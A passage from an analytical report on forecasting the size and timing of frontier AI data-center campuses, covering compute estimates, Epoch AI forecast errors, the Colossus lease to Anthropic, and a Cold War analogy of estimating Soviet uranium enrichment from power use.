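| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 |

At 2,090 watts per chip, 833 MW would power about 399,000 chips, or 1.01 million H100-equivalents. Their peak performance would be 2.0 × 10^21 operations per second. Stargate Abilene is almost identical, with an estimated 2.02 × 10^21 operations per second from 824 MW.

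How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips and the cooling. With Trainium2 chips and a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4, a gigawatt would provide 1.07 × 10^21 operations per second. With the Google chips assumed for Omaha's third building and a ratio of 1.2, it would provide 2.32 × 10^21. An outsider who knows the power but not the chips could therefore misjudge the computing capacity by a factor of about two.

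### From chips to one training run

The size of a training run depends on three more numbers. One is utilization, the share of the chips' peak performance that the run achieves.

training operations = peak operations per second × share of campus × utilization × seconds of training

A single training run can use nearly a whole campus. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona, which had about 58,000 H100-equivalents a few months later. Other campuses are split among several runs. Elon Musk posted in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, according to BASENOR's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*. An equal split would give each model one-seventh of the campus, though the largest presumably got more. Half a campus is a reasonable middle assumption for its largest run.

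Estimates of utilization vary almost as much. The Information reported about 11 percent for xAI's roughly 500,000 chips, while AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes 40 percent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. It assumes less for reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its successes, because the chips spend much of that time generating answers. As developers do more reinforcement learning, average utilization may fall.

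Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that extending them beyond about nine months makes little economic sense.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 1.07 × 10^21 | 2.00 × 10^21 | 2.32 × 10^21 |
| Share of campus | One-seventh | Half | All |
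| Utilization | 11% | 25% | 40% |
| Length of run (days) | 90 | 120 | 270 |
| Total operations | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The middle column works out as:

2.0 × 10^21 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 120 × 86,400 = 2.6 × 10^27

The high total is about 165 times the low one, but a campus is unlikely to be at the same extreme on all four lines. Treating the four errors as independent narrows the range to about 5 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^27 operations. All these totals assume 8-bit arithmetic, and a 16-bit run would get about half as many operations from the same chips.

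The formula closely matches an estimate for one past training run. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. Under the middle assumptions for everything else, the campus could have performed 5.1 × 10^26 operations in one run. xAI trained Grok 4 there, and Epoch AI estimates that run, the largest it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The match may be partly luck, because errors in the assumed share, utilization and run length could have canceled out.

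### How much computing goes to final training runs?

Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with all spending on computing for research and development (R&D), which also covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
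| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese companies, so only the OpenAI figure describes a developer with frontier-scale campuses, and it is two years old.

Developers also need chips to serve their users. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D spending, they accounted for about 5 percent of the total.

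A training run that takes half a campus for 120 days uses 16 percent of the computing the campus can do in a year. If the developer has three campuses of that size, the run uses a little over 5 percent of its yearly computing. A new campus is therefore better evidence of added capacity for research and serving users than of an upcoming model of a particular size.

### Why power understates growth

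The single-site records that Epoch AI tracks, which double every seven months for computing capacity and every ten for power, give the yearly gain in computing per watt:

yearly gain = 2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/10) = 3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43

The result is only approximate, because different campuses can hold the two records, as New Carlisle and Colossus 2 do now. Other data give similar figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that computing per watt at leading sites grew 1.34 times a year from 2019 to March 2025. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's total power grew from 0.2 to 1.9 GW, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about 17 times. This implies that its computing per watt also grew about 1.34 times a year, but Epoch AI calculated the capacity from the power and Nvidia's chip specifications, so it isn't a separate measurement.

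Assuming that computing capacity grows only as fast as power leads to an error that compounds over time. If both records keep growing at these rates for three years, power will grow about 12 times and computing capacity about 35 times, so a forecast based on that assumption would be too low by a factor of almost three.

The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than single-site capacity. Longer runs explain most of the difference, since 3.3 times the capacity running for 1.4 times as long performs 4.6 times the operations. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, developers will need more chips, better utilization or several campuses to sustain that growth.

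### What can change without new construction?

A company can raise a building's computing capacity by replacing its chips. Swapping H100s for GB200s would provide 76 percent more capacity from the same IT power. Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 1's capacity rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 280,000 in July 2025, fell to 210,000 that September and returned to 280,000 in November. The first increase needed more power, but the later changes would have been very hard to predict from the power supply. Replacing old chips with much denser racks may require new cooling equipment, which could be visible in satellite images.

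Developers can also move chips between serving users and training, sometimes without changing any equipment. NVIDIA reports that OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3 Codex on GB200 systems. If a developer serves users from half of a campus and then switches that half to training, its next training run can be twice as large. This requires no change outside the buildings, and power use may not change much either.

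Several campuses can also share one training run. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin have about 1.19 million H100-equivalents between them, more than any single campus. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread runs over several sites as power becomes harder to find in one place.

xAI's experience suggests that this is still difficult. It had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

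A company can more easily run different stages of training at different sites than split one stage across them, because it only has to move the model between stages instead of constantly exchanging data. In May 2026, Musk described a new version of Grok as "partially trained on Colossus 2," according to BASENOR's *Grok Gets Major Upgrades*. The coding company Cursor used the same campus for one stage of training its Composer model, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. So even if a company says it trained a model at a campus, some of the training may have happened elsewhere.

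Better methods can improve models without new chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) argues that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though its final training run was probably smaller. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth as much pre-training, though the figure varies by task.

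Grok 4 had an exceptionally large training run, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Even a perfect estimate of Grok 4's training operations would have been a poor guide to how it ranked against other models.

More computing power improves models built with the same methods, so campus size is more useful for comparing one developer's successive models than for comparing rivals' models. But a developer may release a new model without a new large pre-training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* points to a gap of about 14 months between two such models, during which OpenAI released GPT-5 and several updates.

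### Colossus and the wrong developer

A forecaster in 2024 could have correctly predicted Colossus 1's location, size and opening date but still named the wrong developer for 2026. xAI built the site and used it for its own models for about 20 months. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, with more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips, and was to receive the capacity within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

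The deal shifted a large amount of computing capacity from one frontier developer to another. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was using 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million. Colossus 1's 280,000 were therefore nearly half of xAI's capacity, and they increased Anthropic's by almost a quarter without any new construction.

SpaceX's stock market filing showed that its agreements with Anthropic also covered some of the capacity at Colossus 2, according to Cleanview, so early reports that xAI would keep using the site were only partly right. Anthropic was originally to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Later amendments raise this to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026. The total could be as high as $120.5 billion, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

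SpaceX has other tenants. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 chips. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), by late November SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting computing to those two companies, and Musk had sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

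The payments roughly indicate how many chips SpaceX has rented out. Google is paying about $8,400 per chip each month. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 370,000 chips, nearly half of the roughly 770,000 at the two Colossus sites in mid-2026. Anthropic may have more than that, because Colossus 1's older chips should be cheaper. Its share may be less than half by now, though, because SpaceX has kept adding chips.

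A lease doesn't show what Anthropic uses a site for. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve users, because its mixture of chip types made it inefficient for training. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) cites Musk's explanation that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Leasing Colossus 1 could still help Anthropic train larger models, since moving users there would free chips at its other sites.

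The chips could change users again by early April 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that either company can leave with 90 days' notice, and that the first agreement allows notice from January 2027. Musk has also reserved the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

Colossus is unusual because its owner was a frontier developer. Frontier developers normally rent, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Outsiders therefore have to keep checking who uses a campus after it opens.

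### How long before a model appears?

At each of three recent campuses, the first chips started running five to nine months before the release of the first model known or thought to have used the campus.

| Campus | First operation | Model | Release | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Abilene | September 2025 | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 7 |
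| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | Grok update | May 2026 | 7 |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 9 |

The evidence is strongest for Abilene because OpenAI says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.5 there. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) gives the release date. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5, but the model's link to Colossus 2 is inferred from Musk's statement that xAI had moved its training there.

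Some of these delays may be overestimates, because developers don't always disclose where they train. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. If it trained that model at Abilene, the delay there was only four or five months. NVIDIA also says, without naming the models, that a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips it set up with OpenAI had completed several large training runs by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

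Part of the delay comes after the main training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's run probably ended in September 2024, about five months before OpenAI released the model. In late May 2026, Musk said xAI had finished the main training of a 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok model and would release it in two to three weeks, according to BASENOR's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks*. If xAI released that model as Grok 4.5, as its use of Cursor's data suggests, the wait was about six weeks.

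A model can also be late even when its campus starts on time. xAI intended to train Grok 5 on Colossus 2 and release it by the end of 2025, but missed that date, according to R&D World.

For Abilene, the delay added seven months to the 14 months of warning that outsiders had for the first building, so someone who noticed Crusoe's announcement in July 2024 had 21 months before GPT-5.5 came out. That model couldn't have used the whole campus, because only the first two buildings, with about 255,000 H100-equivalents, were running when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started around November 1, 2026. If the same five-to-nine-month delay applies, the first model trained with the full campus will appear between about April and August 2027.

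## How far ahead can forecasters see the largest campuses?

Forecasters can identify most candidates for the world's largest campus one to two years before they open, and a few of them three years before. They are worse at predicting when a campus will reach a given size. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power, and all five missed their forecast dates. A list of sites under construction is therefore a better guide to how large the biggest campus could be by a given date than to how large it will be.

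### From a list of sites to a forecast

A forecaster estimates how much capacity each campus will have on a given date, then takes the highest figure:

largest campus on a date = highest projected capacity of any listed campus on that date

Epoch AI projects that the largest campus at the end of 2027 will be QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 2.25 million H100-equivalents. It projects 2.01 million at Goodnight, a Texas campus that Google probably owns, and 1.82 million at Colossus 2.

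This figure is likely to be too high, because Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings. Choosing the highest of several estimates also tends to select an overestimate. Suppose three campuses will each have 2 million H100-equivalents, but a forecaster estimates 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5 million. The forecast for the largest campus will then be 2.5 million, which is 0.5 million too high.

The forecast may be too low if the forecaster missed a campus or if a company expands a listed campus sooner than expected.

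Epoch AI lists a campus only after construction has begun, which limits how far ahead its list is useful. The three campuses that have reached 1 GW took between 16 months (xAI's Colossus 2) and 29 months (Abilene) from land clearing. Unless somebody builds faster than xAI did, any campus that will reach 1 GW in the next 15 months has already broken ground. Further ahead, campuses that haven't been started can overtake the listed ones, and after about two and a half years the list will be missing many of the likely candidates for largest campus. For slow projects such as Hyperion, the list gives three years' warning.

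### The five forecasts from November 2025

Epoch AI gave its forecasts in facility power, but its timelines now use IT power. The table converts between the two with a ratio of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power at the end of that month (MW) | Reached 1 GW | Error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 750 | March 2026 | 2 |
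| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 330 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 | 390 | Not reached | No date expected |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 440 | July 2027 (projected) | 14 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 580 | November 2026 | 4 |

Errors of two to four months were large for such short forecasts. Counting from early November 2025, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as Epoch AI had expected.

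Epoch AI had described the Fayetteville campus in Georgia, which it now calls Fairwater Atlanta, as borderline. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the campus doubled to 636 MW of IT power in June 2026 and is not projected to grow further. That is about 760 MW of facility power, or 890 MW at the higher ratio. Two more buildings are going up there, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

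Among the campuses still expected to reach 1 GW, Prometheus had the largest forecast error, partly because its tents had to wait for gas plants. Epoch AI doesn't expect the last set of tents to run until July 2028.

The forecasts were more accurate for the total than for individual campuses. They implied that the five campuses would have at least 5 GW of facility power by the end of July 2026, and the campuses had about 4.2 GW. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle were each somewhat above 1 GW by then, which partly offset the shortfalls elsewhere.

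Epoch AI also did well on some details. It expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and Microsoft announced it in April. It also expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Late in November it still listed the campus at 1.11 million and 946 MW of IT power, but within days it raised those figures to 1.475 million and 1,246 MW, which made Colossus 2 the largest campus by both measures.

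These results depend on Epoch AI's own estimates of what happened. Epoch AI dated New Carlisle's last step to 1 GW by assuming the buildings would take as long as earlier ones, so the two-month error could easily be one month or three. Epoch AI has revised some estimates of the recent past by much more. In June 2026, it listed Prometheus as setting the record for computing capacity twice that year, most recently with 760,000 H100-equivalents in May. It now puts the campus at 419,000 for that month, which was never a record.

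### How the longer forecasts have changed

Nobody can check forecasts for 2027 and 2028 yet, but revisions to them give some idea of how reliable they are. The table shows capacity in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Campus | November 2025 | June 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | First phase in January 2028, 5 when complete | 3.7 in January 2028 | 2.8 at the end of 2028, 5.2 at the end of 2029 |
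| Fairwater Wisconsin | 5 by September 2027 | 0.9 in February 2027 | 0.9 in February 2027, 4.5 in May 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not mentioned | 1.0 in November 2026, 3.5 in November 2027 | 0.5 at the end of 2026, 2.3 in November 2027 |

Hyperion's planned final size has hardly changed, but its first phase is now expected almost a year later. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI still projected that the campus would have 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. Three weeks later, using Entergy's dates for its gas plants, it projected 1,117 MW at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year after that. Hyperion had been the largest campus expected at the start of 2028, and the revision removed it from the forecast for that date.

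Microsoft's planned Fairwater Wisconsin campus has shrunk, and its expected completion has slipped by eight months. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027, from four buildings of around a gigawatt each, and warned that this estimate was more speculative than most. Microsoft then changed the design. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 crews were preparing the ground for nine smaller buildings. It now expects 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power, which is 18 percent below the earlier projection. Comparing the IT figure directly with the earlier facility figure would make the cut look like almost a third.

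The projected completion date for the Cedar Rapids campus has not changed since June, but its projected computing capacity has fallen by more than a third. The biggest cut came in October, when Epoch AI changed its assumptions, replacing many of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips with 202,000 older B300s. The power estimate looks sounder. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* estimates that the first phase will need 448 MW of IT power, or about 627 MW for the whole facility, which is close to the 616 MW that a shell company had requested from the grid.

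The unchanged date at Cedar Rapids isn't strong evidence that the project is on time. Epoch AI has kept the date from a July 2025 statement by a QTS spokesperson, who also expected the first phase in late 2026. In October the cooling equipment was in place, but the many cars and trucks beside the buildings suggested crews were still testing the buildings.

Epoch AI's forecast for the Goodnight campus has a similar weakness. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the first building to be running within days. By late July, it had moved that date to December 15 in *Goodnight*, but it still expected the full six-building campus to be complete in October 2027. The campus would meet that date if it took 29 months, as Abilene did. But its first building is on course to take 19 months, compared with 16 at Abilene. If the last building is also three months slower, the campus won't be complete until January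 2028.

### A ceiling for 2027 and 2028

The following record-holders are from Epoch AI's latest projections. Epoch made these projections between July and November 2026, so some are more out of date than others.

| From | Most computing capacity | Millions of H100-equivalents | Most IT power | MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Colossus 2 | 1.48 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.82 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 |
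| October 2027 | Goodnight | 2.01 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 2.25 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 |
| March 2028 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 2.25 | New Carlisle | 1,925 |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.53 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 |

The ceiling is therefore 2.25 million H100-equivalents and 1,531 MW at the end of 2027, rising to 4.53 million H100-equivalents and 2,263 MW at the end of 2028. The power estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4, so a cautious forecaster would raise the power ceilings to about 2,140 and 3,170 MW.

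Delays would reduce the projected size of the largest campus at the end of 2027. If every campus opened four months later than projected, the median error among the five November 2025 forecasts, neither Goodnight nor Cedar Rapids would open by then. Colossus 2 would be the largest, with 1.82 million H100-equivalents. The figures for the end of 2028 wouldn't change.

Fairwater Wisconsin has already been delayed by eight months. If every campus were that late, Fairwater's new buildings would open in January 2029, and the 2028 figures would fall to 2.25 million H100-equivalents at Cedar Rapids and 1,925 MW at New Carlisle. The drop would probably be smaller, because some of Fairwater's nine buildings should open before the others. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County could also make up for Fairwater's delay, but only if it opens nearly on time, because Epoch AI projects that it will reach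 4.2 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028.

The computing ceiling for 2028 also depends on chips that nobody has installed yet. Fairwater's running building has about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the whole campus would reach 2.7 million H100-equivalents, rather than the projected 4.5 million. The projection assumes that better chips will supply the remaining two-fifths.

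### How one missed campus would break the ceiling

Suppose a company began clearing land beside an empty warehouse at the end of August 2026, and no tracker noticed. At the pace of Colossus 2, its first chips would be running in April 2027 and it would have 946 MW of IT power by mid-December 2027. The chips Epoch AI expects in the second phase of Cedar Rapids would give it:

H100-equivalents per MW = (2,251,000 − 510,000) ÷ (1,133 − 448) ≈ 2,540

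computing capacity = 946 × 2,540 ≈ 2.4 million H100-equivalents

That is 7 percent above the computing ceiling for the end of 2027, but 946 MW would be well below the power ceiling of 1,531 MW.

The 2028 ceiling leaves more time for an unforeseen campus to be built. A company could break ground as late as mid-September 2027 and still have 946 MW running by the end of 2028. That campus would have only about half the computing capacity projected for Fairwater Wisconsin, so a new campus would have to be nearly twice as large to exceed the ceiling. But if Fairwater and Shackelford were both late, a campus with 2.4 million H100-equivalents could be enough.

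Colossus 2 would have exceeded a ceiling of this kind. A forecaster in January 2025 who knew about every campus in Epoch AI's current database that was then under construction, and correctly predicted how each would grow, would have expected the largest in mid-June 2026 to be Fairwater Atlanta, with 769,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, where crews started clearing land at the end of February 2025, had 1.11 million by then, or 45 percent more.

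A campus in an existing warehouse is easy to miss early on. Epoch AI learned about Goodnight from the data company Aterio, but reporters and data companies have less to notice when a company moves into a warehouse than when it buys hundreds of acres of farmland.

Known campuses can also exceed a forecast ceiling. In June 2026, Epoch AI's list showed no campus above 1.1 million H100-equivalents until October 2027, but Colossus 2 passed that figure by a third within six months. An early sign was visible by mid-June, when the roof of its third building was already half complete. In August, Epoch AI added a 585 MW expansion due in February 2027, and by the end of November it credited the campus with about half of that increase. When using a ceiling, it therefore helps to check which existing campuses have unfinished buildings or spare land, even if the projections show no expansion.

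### What can forecasters say beyond three years?

For the years after about 2029, forecasters can say more about the total capacity companies might build than about particular campuses. Turbine makers' order books, for example, extend to 2031 but rarely show where a turbine will go.

Turbine orders can sometimes reveal one company's plans. In 2025, SemiAnalysis calculated that xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of the order book at Solaris, a turbine rental company. About 240 MW was at Colossus 1, leaving 900 MW for other sites. Dividing by 1.4 to convert generating capacity to IT power gives about 640 MW. Forecasters could infer a large expansion from these orders, but not where the turbines would stay. Because rental turbines arrive quickly, such orders give a year or two of notice rather than four or five.

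Utility plans extend further, but their dates can be badly wrong. The regional grid operator MISO planned for Microsoft to need 1,480 MW in 2026 at Mount Pleasant, the site of Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has about 440 MW of facility power now and will have 880 MW in February 2027. It won't need 1,480 MW until some of the nine new buildings open. Plans are more useful when a utility is building a power plant for a named campus. Epoch AI can give a date for Hyperion's second stage, which is three years away, only because of Entergy's schedule for its third gas plant.

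Company spending gives another estimate of total IT power, but not of the size of individual campuses. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, a company that spends $380 billion on AI data centers would get roughly 10 GW, which could be four campuses the size of Fairwater Wisconsin or nine the size of Cedar Rapids.

Spending can't keep growing at the recent rate without outside money. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Construction won't necessarily stop soon. In an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But forecasts for 2030 depend partly on how much money lenders and investors are willing to provide.

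### Is it better to extend the trend?

A forecaster could ignore construction and assume that the largest campus will keep growing at its past rate. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to early 2025, while their power needs doubled every year. In its summary of that research, Epoch AI projected that the leading supercomputer would need 9 GW in 2030 if the trend continued.

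The largest campuses are ahead of that trend so far. Halving 9 GW for each year before 2030 gives about 0.6 GW for 2026, but Colossus 2 already has about 1.7 GW of facility power. The same method gives 2.25 GW for 2028, fairly close to the 2.7 GW now projected for Fairwater Wisconsin. A 9 GW campus would cost around $285 billion at today's prices, nearly four times the projected cost of Hyperion.

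Computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and extending this faster trend gives much higher numbers. Epoch AI extended it to April 2028, and the last row of the table extends it to the end of that year. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Date | Trend | List in June 2026 | Latest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.48 (current estimate) |
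| End of 2027 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| April 2028 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 2.25 |
| End of 2028 | 17 | Not covered | 4.53 |

The trend was closer than the list for December 2026, though one good result six months ahead doesn't prove much. The trend is based on ten past records, two of which were the Prometheus figures that Epoch AI has since lowered. When Epoch AI added random errors to its data and repeated the calculation, it got growth rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Even the slowest would take the record from 1.48 million now to about 3.6 million at the end of 2027, well above anything on the latest list.

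The list is more believable for the end of 2027. The trend implies a campus with 5.2 million H100-equivalents by then, which would need about 2,050 MW of IT power with the chips expected at Cedar Rapids. No listed campus is due to have that much, and a company starting today would have to build more than twice as much as xAI built at Colossus 2, and do it in less time. In June, Epoch AI expected the record to return to the trend around the start of 2028, but that forecast depended on Hyperion and Cedar Rapids, and Epoch has since cut its projections for both.

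The end of 2028 is harder to judge because companies still have time to start campuses that could break the record. Reaching the trend's 17 million would take about 6,700 MW with the same chips, three times the power projected for Fairwater Wisconsin. With chips twice as efficient, it would still take about 1.5 times Fairwater's projected power. The largest campus will therefore probably be much closer to the list's 4.5 million than to 17 million.

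Beyond 2028, forecasters can estimate the size of the largest campus only by extrapolating the trend, and the estimate is very uncertain. Over three years, Epoch AI's range of growth rates would multiply today's record by between 12 and 133.

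## Do governments get enough warning to act?

Governments have used electricity to track a secret technology before. In the 1950s, American intelligence wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union could make. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The main way to concentrate it was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The pumps used so much electricity that analysts could estimate a plant's output from its power supply.

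### How the CIA read a censored photograph

Henry Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves made such an estimate. Reeves had previously controlled the flow of electricity around Boston. In August 1958 he noticed that the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* had printed a photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid. A diagram on the wall showed power plants, transmission lines and substations, but censors had taped over the names and meters.

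Reeves recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm on the board because its lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Some dots on the board seemed to represent generators, and the number of dots at two other plants matched what British visitors had seen in 1957. He worked outward from there, using about 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 reports from visiting delegations, and roughly 25 local photographs. Camera balloons had also photographed some of the lines.

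A Soviet book said one power line "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from the line's starting point and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant, rather than Sverdlovsk.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant used 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed it that July, and analysts concluded that his estimate was about 10 percent too high, which puts the true figure around 910 MW. Reeves had also found that up to 100 MW was going to an unidentified complex farther north, but he couldn't work out from its electricity use what the complex did. The U-2 photographs showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

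Reeves was measuring a plant that was already running, but plans for the grid could have given some advance notice. He relied heavily on a 1948 journal report about the expansion of the Urals power system, and he correctly took the expansion to be mainly for atomic industry. In response to a request, the National Photographic Interpretation Center (1961) later checked two power lines thought to be under construction in the Urals and looked for new industries that might explain a large power supply.

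### Why centrifuges weakened the sign

Centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it very fast, need far less electricity. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A diffusion plant uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and a centrifuge plant about 50. If a 1,000 MW diffusion plant runs all year:

yearly output = 1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,400 ≈ 3.65 million units

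power needed with centrifuges = 3,650,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 21,000 kilowatts, or 21 MW

Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units. Doing that over a year requires about 1,400 kilowatts with diffusion but less than 30 with centrifuges, which is under a third of what one standard Nvidia rack draws. The Soviet Union began using centrifuges at Verkh Neyvinsk in the 1960s. An analyst estimating the site's output from its power use would have guessed too low if they still assumed it used only diffusion.

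### How far the comparison with AI holds

The largest AI campuses use power on the same scale as that diffusion plant, and for a given type of chip their computing capacity also rises in proportion to power. Chips are also becoming more efficient, but more gradually. At the recent rate of improvement, by a factor of 1.34 to 1.43 a year, computing per watt would take 11 to 13 years to match the efficiency gain that centrifuges brought to enrichment. So far companies have used the gains to add computing capacity rather than cut power use. A sudden jump in chip efficiency, or a training method that needed far less computing, would make power use a weaker warning sign, much as centrifuges did for enrichment.

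The comparison fails when it comes to what a site is used for, because a diffusion plant can only enrich uranium, whereas an AI campus can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or switch to another developer within a month. In this respect, an AI campus is more like the unidentified complex in the north, where Reeves knew the power supply but not the complex's purpose.

According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, the Soviet Union put its nuclear facilities in ten closed cities that didn't appear on maps. American developers, by contrast, usually announce their campuses, though a hidden foreign campus would be a harder case. Slow analysis also leaves less time to act. Reeves needed eight months to get from the photograph to an estimate, and Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that he hadn't expected U-2 pictures of atomic plants to take months of expert work to interpret.

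### What American authorities can see before the public

Developers have to give American officials information about domestic campuses in advance, but each authority has only part of it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who else may see it early |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | The utility, then the grid operator | State regulators, if they ask |
| Power contract | The utility and the developer | State regulators, often in a confidential filing |
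| Draft air permit | A state or local environmental agency | The EPA, for the largest polluters |
| Answers to statistical surveys | The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Almost nobody, by law |
| Classified satellite images | Intelligence agencies | Officials with security clearance |

Sharing this information could add months of warning. At New Carlisle, county officials were reportedly meeting with Amazon's front company seven months before the first public evidence of a data center. If the officials knew what the company was planning and had told a federal office, the office would have had 25 months of warning for the first buildings instead of 18. At Hyperion, Meta approached Entergy 11 months before the public announcement.

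There is no public sign that any federal office combines these records to track AI campuses. Even grid planners don't know when, where or how large new customers will appear, and they lack the data for accurate studies, according to *Introduction to the Large Loads Task Force, Data Needs, and Flexibility* (2026) by ESIG, a group of grid engineers. In October 2026, the Energy Department told FERC that continuously tracking whether projects enter service, shrink, slip or get canceled would help (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wanted to charge the right customers for new power plants, but the same record would be very useful to a forecaster.

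Legal limits would remain even if agencies wanted to cooperate. Intelligence agencies can photograph foreign campuses freely but need special authorization to photograph domestic ones. EIA plans to conduct its data center survey under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts the answers to statistical uses. EIA couldn't give one campus's figures to officials planning a safety test unless the company agreed.

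### The new American survey

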